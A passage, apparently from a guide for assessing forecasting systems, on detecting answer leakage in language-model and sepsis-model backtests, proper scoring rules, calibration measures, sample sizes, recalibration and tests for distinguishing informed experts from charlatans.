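One way to detect leakage is to check whether forecast error jumps at the training cutoff. Error should rise gradually as a model's legitimate background knowledge goes out of date, but suddenly where memorised outcomes stop. If the error is 0.16 for questions settled just before the cutoff and 0.21 for those settled just after it, the estimated leakage at that date is 0.05. This method requires an accurate cutoff date, enough questions on both sides of it, and no other sudden change, such as a new source of harder questions. It can also miss leakage, because the training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff.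 The jump can then be small even if the model memorised many older outcomes.

The other method compares the model with a "clean" model, one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test has an error of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, a rise of 0.06. On the same questions, the clean model's error rises by 0.02, from 0.19 to 0.21, because the later questions are harder and its knowledge is less recent for them. The remaining 0.04 is the estimate of leakage, so the corrected error for the older questions is 0.18 instead of 0.14. The clean model may be better or worse overall, but recency has to affect both models equally. A very weak model is unsuitable because it benefits little from recent knowledge. When Zhang and Stadie tested a Qwen model with GPT-5 as the clean model, they found no significant leakage. Replacing GPT-5 with the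 much older GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate to 0.055.

They used the planted leaks to check the jump method. The measured jump was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other, but the true average gain from the leaked answers was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy that read them had also learned to lean towards "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff and enlarged the jump. A jump is good evidence that a leak exists, but an assessor should not subtract it from the score as though it were the exact size of the leak.

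Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of a leak in real forecasting models. GPT-5.5's advantage over related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The related models' forecasts had all been recorded in real time, so those models could not have seen the answers. This makes a leak in GPT-5.5's forecasts likely, but one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a change of 0.034, which chance could explain.

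Three other leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs in the comparison across companies. This does not rule out leaks, because the tests could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11, and the planted leaks of one or sixteen documents per question had smaller effects than that. A backtest of this kind therefore cannot show whether one system is better than another by 0.02.

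### What a frozen archive can and cannot exclude

For systems that search, the most reliable protection is an archive saved before the outcome. When FutureSearch poses a question, it collects 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for it, and its forecasting agents can search only those pages in later backtests. This method only works for questions that someone thinks of before the outcome.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using monthly copies of public Reddit discussions that others had already saved. The archive holds about 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, each with the exact time of writing. Each question has a cutoff, and the database returns only what people wrote before it. The questions come from 216 settled markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Nine models forecast each question twice, once from memory alone and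 once with access to the archive.

The archive lowered the mean squared error for eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model's error rose from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues suspect that its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence. Searching helped most with sports and awards, where people on Reddit discuss concrete facts before the event.

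The archive did the most harm on entertainment questions. Nearly all of these asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always "no". Without the archive, the models stayed close to the base rate and were usually right. With it, they found posts by excited fans and treated the enthusiasm as evidence. A search tool that let through pages published after the forecast date could have hidden this weakness, since a single page with the final chart would have corrected the error.

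Freezing the archive doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. All nine models were released before the test period. Answering from memory alone, they had errors between 0.214 and 0.375, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time, so there is little reason to suspect that they had memorised the answers. A newer model might well have seen the outcomes of these markets in training, so it needs to be tested on newer questions.

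The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. To make sure the archive contained useful evidence, Ye and colleagues kept only markets where an automated check found that its posts strongly supported the known outcome. Nobody could select questions this way before the outcome was known, so the results probably overstate how much searching helps. The archive also leaves out posts with few votes, and some of the votes may date from after a question's cutoff. In half the markets, the forecast came at most 23 days before the close, so the test provides little evidence about longer horizons.

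### Answers that come from the people being advised

A sepsis alarm is meant to warn doctors, but its risk score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. The doctor orders blood cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test (a blood test used to judge how ill the patient is), and these orders enter the electronic record that the model uses to calculate the score. When the score is compared with the final diagnosis, it looks like a successful forecast, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first.

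Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used records of 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the AUROC three times, each time leaving out more of the late scores:

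| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those that also came before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Before the doctors acted, this model could not tell which patients would develop sepsis.

Part of the fall in the Epic model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from earlier scores having less data behind them, rather than from copying the doctors. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall shows the effect of having less data, then less data accounts for roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall, and reliance on the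 doctors accounts for the rest. This split is rough, but the hospital has the same problem whatever the exact split, because it wanted a warning before its staff had noticed anything.

Hiding the model's scores from staff in a silent trial does not by itself prevent this kind of leakage, because the model receives the doctors' orders in daily use just as it does in a backtest. The assessor has to decide which forecasts would have come early enough to give the staff new information, and count only those.

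A more recent study, which appears to contradict the Michigan result, tested a different model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of version 2, which each health system retrains on its own patients. The trial covered 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research; 0.94 under SEP-1, the basis for official quality reports; and 0.85 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which public health agencies use for surveillance. Leaving out scores that came after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly under SEP-1 but not under the other two definitions.

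Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that the model did not get significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis is too favourable. Under Sepsis-3, sepsis counts as beginning at the first culture or antibiotic. The main analysis already used only scores from before that moment, so leaving out scores that followed a culture or antibiotic order could hardly change the result. The Adult Sepsis Event definition also relies partly on cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 does not use the lactate test in this way, and when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

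An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than guessing, so version 2 probably provides some early information, though many of its alarms are false. It is hard to tell from these two studies how much better it is than version 1, because they covered different patients. About two-thirds of the visits in the newer study were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, most of whom are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. The Michigan study included only patients staying in hospital. The newer results also don't help hospitals that still use version 1. According to Epic, 125 health care organisations were running version 1 in May 2025, and 78 were running version 2.

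### A checklist by type of system

The assessor should go through the relevant row before looking at any score, and ask the developer for written evidence on each point. If a check is impossible, a good backtest score should not count in the system's favour.

| Type of system | How the answer can get in | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model trained on one outcome | Orders, treatments or notes by staff who already suspect the condition; codes that staff enter after discharge | List when each input becomes available. Count only scores from before the first sign that staff had noticed. Repeat the test with a simple model that uses no staff decisions. Make sure the definition of the outcome does not depend on those same decisions. |
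| Weather, flood or other numerical model | Corrected measurements; test events that are also in the training data | Use the inputs as they stood on the information date. Train on earlier years and test on later ones. |
| Language model without search | Memorised outcomes; wording or selection that reveals the answer | Use questions settled after the model's release. Keep only those for which every answer was possible by the test date. Give the wording alone to a weak model. For older questions, look for a jump at the cutoff or compare with a clean model. |
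| Language model with search | All of the above; updated pages; rankings that reflect later events | Use an archive saved before the outcome. Search it for the names of surprise winners and see whether later news turns up. Read the search logs for the best forecasts. Note whether the archive contains market prices, which the system could copy. |
| Online service that the vendor keeps updating | New training data or hidden instructions at any time | Get a fixed version and its release date in writing. If the vendor refuses, accept only a prospective test. |

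## Measuring calibration and accuracy

Once an assessor has recorded the forecasts and ruled out leakage, they can score them. The simplest measure is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, but it ignores how confident each forecast is. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, note that forecasts of 55% and 95% give the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. A system can also score well on rare events by always answering "no".

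### Scores that reward honest forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast that a river will flood scores 0.04 if it floods and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A forecaster can't expect to improve this score by misreporting. Suppose it believes that the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Its expected penalty is

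*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* = *q*, so honest reporting minimises the expected penalty.

Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Some intuitive scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster who believed the risk was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Training a system on that score would teach it to report every risk below 50% as 0%.

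The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score penalizes a confident mistake far more than the Brier score does, because the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave a dam failure a 1% chance gets almost the same Brier score as one who gave it 0%. People downstream might have prepared for a 1% risk but not for an event forecast as impossible, so the logarithmic score is the better choice where wrongly ruling out an event could kill people.

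The Brier score is usually more practical than the logarithmic score for routine comparisons. One wrongly recorded event can dominate a logarithmic score, and one 0% forecast for an event that happens makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Some evaluators therefore raise every 0% to a small minimum such as 0.1%. That minimum determines the worst possible penalty, so the assessor should record it in the register before the test. The system should also report enough decimal places to distinguish 0.4% from 0.0001%, since both round to 0%.

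### What the Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, the assessor groups the cases by forecast. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and how often the event happened in that group. Resolution is the average squared difference between how often the event happened in each group and the base rate. Both averages weight each group by its number of cases. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the outcomes.

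Suppose a system forecasts whether an event will occur in each of 1,000 cases. It gives 800 cases a 5% chance, and the event occurs in 40 of them. It gives the other 200 a 30% chance, and the event occurs in 60. The stated probabilities match the frequencies exactly, so the calibration error is zero. The base rate is 10%, which makes the uncertainty 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The resolution is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.010. The Brier score is therefore 0.090 − 0.010 = 0.080. A forecaster who says 10% every time is also perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so their score is 0.090.

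The third forecaster in this table sorts the cases into the same two groups but exaggerates the difference between them, forecasting 1% for the first and 60% for the second.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 5% or 30% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.72 |
| 1% or 60% | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.72 |

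The decomposition shows that the third forecaster separates the cases as well as the second does, but that its probabilities need correcting. Its Brier score alone might make it look worthless, because that score is worse than the base rate's.

The decomposition also shows why scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Li and colleagues gave six language models only the wording of 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Claude Opus's score improved from 0.207 on questions settled by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on those settled from mid-2025, after its training cutoff, whose outcomes it could not have memorised. The improvement came from more lopsided outcomes among the later questions, which reduced the uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215. Opus's resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, which worsened the score, but a drop in calibration error from 0.023 to 0.012 offset most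 of that. Opus's advantage over forecasting the base rate was slightly smaller on the later questions.

For current language models, poor resolution can be a bigger problem than poor calibration. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four models on 144 questions from two prediction markets, giving each model the same search results, saved while the events were still open. The average of the four forecasts was as well calibrated as the market price but had about half its resolution. On the last forecast before each event, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market.

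One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a certain week. All four models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine the worst shortfalls, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not received as to misreadings like this one. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards can't supply that information.

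### Plots and measures of calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The assessor sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the average forecast. The points of a well-calibrated forecaster lie near the diagonal. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. These are five of the ten bins for Claude Opus 4.5:

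| Bin | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | How often the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 35% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

Events happened more often than the lowest forecasts implied and less often than the highest forecasts implied, which is the typical pattern of overconfidence. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result in the top bin, even though it has only 20 forecasts. If the true frequency were 95%, 14 or fewer events in 20 independent cases would occur about once in 3,000 such tests.

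The calibration slope and intercept summarise the diagram in two numbers. The assessor converts each forecast to odds, takes the logarithm, and fits

log odds of the event = intercept + slope × log odds of the forecast

Perfect calibration means a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, the true odds are the square root of the stated odds. A forecast of 90%, or 9 to 1, corresponds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A forecast of 1% corresponds to about 9%, so a flood office that ignored such forecasts would be taking about nine times the risk it thought. The intercept shows whether the forecasts are too low or too high overall. Statisticians usually estimate it with the slope fixed at 1, so that it measures only this overall error.

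Most papers on language models report a single number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.120, or 12 percentage points, in Nel's test.

Expected calibration error is biased upwards in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of thirty events a 35% chance, the share that happen will still differ somewhat from 35% by chance. The measure counts every such gap as positive, so gaps in different bins don't cancel out. Wang and colleagues tested two models on 287 questions, using ten bins, and report an expected calibration error of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would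 have an average error of about 0.06. Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but Opus's is too large to be explained by chance, at least if the questions were independent.

An assessor can measure this bias by simulation:

1. Keep the system's actual forecasts.
2. Have a computer draw random outcomes with exactly those probabilities.
3. Calculate the expected calibration error, and repeat a thousand times.
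4. Compare the real figure with this range.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared the errors in language models' estimates of success rates on three sets of cybersecurity tasks with the errors that chance alone could produce. In the two sets with 40 tasks behind each estimate, chance could produce an error of up to 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points, and no model's error exceeded that limit. In the third set, with 1,507 tasks behind each estimate, the limit was 0.6 points. The models' errors there, of 2.1 to 4.5 points, were clearly not due to chance alone, but they would have gone unnoticed in the smaller sets.

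Ten equal-width bins are also a poor choice for rare events. If all the forecasts are below 10%, they fall into one bin, where forecasts that are too low cancel out those that are too high. Bins with equal numbers of cases work better.

A forecaster can have a low calibration error without being accurate, for example by always saying 10% when about 10% of the events happen. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that a lower calibration error does not always come with a lower Brier score.

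### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Most studies of sepsis models report the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The forecaster that gives 5% or 30% and the one that gives 1% or 60% both have an AUROC of 0.72, because they rank the cases identically. Dividing every probability by ten would also leave the AUROC unchanged. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, but this doesn't show how likely sepsis is for a patient with a score of 40.

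Ranking people correctly by risk is enough when a fixed number of them will get help, for example if a nurse has time to visit the ten patients at highest risk. But a rule to evacuate only if the risk exceeds 5% requires the probability itself to be accurate.

Readers should also check how a paper defines AUROC. *Evolving with Open Worlds* defines it as the chance that a model gave higher confidence to a randomly drawn correct answer than to a randomly drawn wrong one. This isn't comparable with the AUROC of a sepsis alarm, which measures how well the alarm separates patients with sepsis from those without it.

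### How many forecasts a test needs

Safety decisions often depend on small probabilities, which take many cases to check. Suppose a system forecasts a 1% risk for each of 1,000 independent cases. If the forecasts are right, about ten events will happen. The assessor decides to reject the forecasts if there are 16 or more events, which would happen in just under 5% of tests of a correct system. If the true risk is 2%, about twenty events will happen, and the test will detect the error about 85% of the time. So it takes about 1,000 forecasts to tell 2% from 1% by the usual standard of 5% significance (the chance of rejecting a correct claim) and 80% power (the chance of detecting the error). With 100 forecasts, the expected number of events would be one if the risk is 1% and two if it is 2%.

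Showing that a risk is very low takes even longer. If the risk were 0.1% per case, the chance of seeing no event in 3,000 independent cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who sees no event in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. A system that makes one forecast a day would take more than eight years to reach 3,000 cases. If one event occurs, the assessor needs about 4,750 cases to reach the same conclusion.

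Comparing two good forecasters also takes many questions, because their scores differ so little. Li and colleagues compared two versions of Claude Opus on the same 1,501 questions. The newer version's Brier score was 0.009 higher (worse), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.017. With 287 similar questions, the margin of error would have been about 0.018 instead of 0.008, too large to distinguish the difference from zero. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, reports that its 50-round evaluation has only marginal statistical power in the range where published scores lie. Scoring both systems on the same questions helps considerably, because it removes the effect of differences in question difficulty.

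### Why related cases count for less

These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent. A sepsis model that gives each of 1,000 patients 480 scores produces 480,000 forecasts, but the errors in one patient's scores tend to be correlated. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent forecasts is to divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of forecasts per patient and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the 480,000 scores are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones.

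Prediction markets have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes *Prophet Arena*, a live benchmark in which models forecast 72,136 yes-or-no markets from only 1,367 events. For instance, the question of who will win a basketball championship can have one market for every team. It is safer to plan a test around the number of events than the number of markets.

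To get a realistic margin of error, the assessor can resample whole groups of related forecasts, such as all those about one patient, storm or event, rather than single forecasts. Tao and colleagues resampled whole questions, each of which had several forecasts made on different days. This method still misses links between questions, since a single surprise from a central bank can settle a dozen questions about different currencies and shares.

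Different forecasters can also make similar errors. Li and colleagues compared the errors of four Claude models on recent questions and found an average correlation of 0.75, so agreement among such models is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Errors that averages hide

Suppose a hospital's system estimates a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them develop it. The point for these patients lies exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, which indicates perfect calibration. But 100 of the 1,000 patients had received an organ transplant, and 30 of those developed sepsis, compared with 70 of the other 900. The system understated the risk for transplant patients by a factor of three and slightly overstated it for everyone else.

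The assessor should name the important subgroups before the test and check the calibration of each one. The best subgroups to choose are those for which an error would be especially harmful, or which were rare in the training data. Each subgroup needs enough cases of its own, so the assessor can rarely check more than a few. With twenty subgroups and a 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated system will on average fail one check by chance.

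A new version of a system can get much worse in one subject while its overall score barely changes. On the 34 geopolitical questions that Li and colleagues asked, the Brier score rose from 0.102 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.229 for Opus 4.6. The difference needs confirming because there were so few questions, but a ministry that used the system for conflict warnings would want to know about it before upgrading.

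Errors at the extremes are also easy to miss. If a system gives 20 of 1,000 cases a 1% risk and the event happens in four of those 20, the error adds less than 0.004 to the expected calibration error. Yet these may be the cases in which someone decided to do nothing. In the test by Tao and colleagues, events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave about 5% happened 38% of the time. The selection of questions probably made this worse, because the test left out those on which the market was already below 10% or above 90%. A 5% forecast in this set therefore often contradicted a market price that implied real uncertainty. The same model might do better on events that everyone considers unlikely.

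### Recalibration and conformal prediction

An assessor with enough forecasts whose outcomes are known can correct a system's miscalibrated forecasts without changing the system. Nel lists three common methods. Platt scaling fits the slope and intercept described above and uses them to adjust each new forecast. Temperature scaling fits only the slope. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the forecast rises, so it is more flexible but needs more data.

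For the forecaster who says 1% or 60%, Platt scaling gives a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of −1.02, which changes 1% to 5% and 60% to 30%. The Brier score falls from 0.099 to 0.080. The resolution stays at 0.010 and the AUROC at 0.72 because the order of the cases does not change. This kind of correction could not help the forecaster who always says 10%.

Isotonic regression makes the forecasts calibrated on average if there are enough past cases, those cases resemble future ones, and a higher forecast means a higher risk. Platt scaling does so only if the errors have the shape its formula assumes. Neither method corrects the forecasts for transplant patients unless the assessor treats those patients as a separate group. The assessor also has to test the corrected forecasts on cases not used for the correction, because the forecasts will look better than they are on the original cases.

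Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It puts a range around a forecast and guarantees how often the range will contain the outcome. Suppose a flood office wants 90% ranges for the river level:

1. It takes 99 past forecasts that played no part in training the model.
2. It calculates how far each was from the actual level, and sorts these errors by size.
3. It finds the 90th smallest error, say 0.4 metres.
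4. It adds and subtracts this from each new forecast, so a forecast of 4.2 metres becomes a range from 3.8 to 4.6 metres.

If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce ranges too wide to be useful. For a yes-or-no event, the method gives "flood", "no flood" or both, and "both" means that the forecast is inconclusive.

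The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If the river floods in one week out of ten, the ranges could be right in every dry week, wrong in every flood, and still meet the guarantee. The flood office should therefore check separately how often the ranges held when the water was high. Higher guarantees also need more past cases, at least 999 for 99.9%.

Both methods depend on the future resembling the past. Conformal prediction specifically requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. A new gauge, a dredged river bed or an updated model can break this assumption, and nothing in the output will show it. Language-model forecasters face the same problem whenever the kind of question changes. In Wang and colleagues' main question set, 62% of the answers were "yes", compared with only 22% in a set of 300 Polymarket questions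 from an earlier run. A correction fitted to the first set could make forecasts for the second far too high. Someone therefore has to keep checking calibration after the system goes into use.

Researchers are also working on corrections designed for language models, such as the trained calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). That paper leaves for future work how to adjust as new information arrives. In their survey, Xu and colleagues say the general aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, and list calibration under changing conditions as an unsolved problem in the field.

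### How well calibrated language models are

Nel reports the most alarming figures, with expected calibration errors between 0.120 and 0.395, and concludes that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. The highest error, for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, is probably an artefact. The model was supposed to give the probability of "yes", but it gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, even though the correct answer was "no" for 60% of them and it got 65% right. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the calculation treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

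Another of Nel's tables, which counts wrong answers, supports this reading. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, 28% of its answers were wrong, while the calibration table implies 66%. That error rate is still far too high for such confidence, but the model was much less overconfident than the headline figure suggests. The numbers for three of the other four models conflict in the same way. Only Claude Opus 4.5's figure, 0.120, looks sound. An assessor can avoid this problem by asking for the probability of a named event and checking a few answers by hand.

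Yang and colleagues report much more favourable results, with small calibration errors in many models. However, the models received current market prices along with the news, so some of that calibration may come from the prices.

The newer tests, which kept market prices from the models, fall between these two. Wang and colleagues also found that letting models search for evidence reduced the expected calibration error for seven of eight models. For the eighth, a small Qwen model, the error rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though the forecasts became slightly more accurate. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models made similar predictions for the tournament and could not beat the betting market, but differed sharply in calibration. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have had little reason to choose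 one over another.

The best current models therefore seem to be fairly well calibrated on average, with errors of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points on questions about public events. Errors of that size are far too large for decisions that depend on whether a risk is 1% or 5%, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that some models are least reliable at low probabilities. None of these tests measured calibration on sepsis, floods or other safety-critical outcomes.

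Test results also apply to the complete system tested, including its search service, and not just to the language model. When Tao and colleagues tested the same Gemini model with results from four search services, its Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255. That 0.043 spread was larger than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four models they compared. If a vendor changes the search service, the old calibration figures may no longer apply, even if the language model is the same.

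## Telling knowledge from luck, base rates and copied forecasts

A forecaster can be well calibrated by always giving the base rate, and in theory can be even without knowing it. Statisticians and economists discovered this while looking for tests that separate experts from charlatans. An assessor should therefore compare a system's forecasts with other forecasts as well as with the outcomes.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

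The statistician Philip Dawid made calibration a standard for judging forecasters in 1982. He proved that anyone who forecasts the true probabilities will be well calibrated in the long run, so a forecaster who stays badly calibrated isn't forecasting the true probabilities. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that good calibration is no evidence of knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing them partly at random.

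This would not work without randomness. Suppose a forecaster follows a fixed rule, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent can ruin the calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If the forecaster rolls dice to choose the forecast, the opponent may know the method but has to choose the weather without seeing that day's roll.

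Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker":

1. Each day, the forecaster picks a probability from a fixed list, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the rainmaker picks rain or no rain. After a set number of days, the forecaster pays the rainmaker an amount equal to the calibration error.
2. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may also involve dice, it could work out each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest value on the list. Over many days, its calibration error would be small.
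3. For every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster therefore has a reply that keeps the error small.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If a player could limit their average loss to some amount by knowing the opponent's strategy, they can achieve the same limit without knowing it, by randomising in the right way.

The forecaster therefore needs no information about the weather. Hart also shows that *N*³ days are enough to keep the calibration error to at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for a maximum error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 for 5 points. As *Calibeating* (2022) notes, such proofs show only that a suitable strategy exists, but other researchers have published explicit procedures. In practice, no opponent controls the river, so the test is usually easier to pass.

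### Harder tests, rivals and contracts

Researchers then looked for a test that charlatans can't pass but that almost never rejects an expert who knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a test manipulable if a charlatan can be nearly certain of passing it by randomising their forecasts, whatever the outcomes. By then, several proofs had extended Foster and Vohra's result from calibration to all tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) avoids this result by assuming that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. An assessor can rarely make that assumption about floods or wars.

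Another way out is to demand more from the expert. Dekel and Feinberg proved in 2006 that a non-manipulable test exists, but they relied on an assumption from set theory called the continuum hypothesis. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one without it. The expert has to hand over a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including histories that never occur. (A frozen computer model could supply this, since a tester can run it on invented histories.)

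The tester has a list of outcome sequences that includes a continuation of every possible history. For each sequence, she finds a point far enough along that the theory gives the real outcomes only a tiny probability of matching it up to there. The theory fails if, however tiny she makes these probabilities, the real outcomes match some listed sequence up to its point. A true theory almost never fails, because the probabilities add up to very little. A charlatan is certain to fail on some outcome sequences, however he randomises.

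This guarantee is limited because the sequences that would expose a charlatan may hardly ever occur. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any finite set of theories, a charlatan can randomise so that he would almost certainly pass if any one of them were true.

Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and compare the two products. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. If it rains on five days out of ten, the first forecaster's product is 135 times the second's. Neither gives the true probability of 50%, but the first is clearly the better guide. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that if one of the two forecasters is right, this method will identify which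 one with high probability after a fixed number of days, not counting days on which the forecasts are similar.

Winning a comparison doesn't show that a forecast is good. Two forecasters with no real knowledge can both pass some comparative tests, so users should include a forecast whose quality they already know.

A buyer can also try to write a contract that only experts would accept. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) prove that this is impossible if experts differ from charlatans only in what they know at the start. If experts can learn more after signing, a contract can attract them and deter some charlatans. Suppose, in a version of their example with invented sums, that a treatment has either a 75% or a 25% chance of working. The forecaster receives $450, names the outcome he considers less likely, and pays $1,000 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who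 finds both possibilities equally plausible expects to pay $500, so he declines. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right possibility three times in four, which reduces his expected penalty to $375. The contract is then worth accepting if the study costs less than $75. A charlatan who is confident in one possibility will still sign, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract deters every charlatan.

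*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes paying each of two rivals according to how much better its Brier score is than the other's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert gains on average, whatever the rival predicts. An uninformed expert who plans for the worst case, in which the rival knows the truth, expects to lose money and refuses the contract. The contract works even when there is only one outcome to score, but it deters only uninformed experts who are that cautious, and the founders of a startup might well take the gamble. A hospital can still use the idea by tying part of a vendor's fee to how much the vendor's forecasts improve on those the hospital already has.

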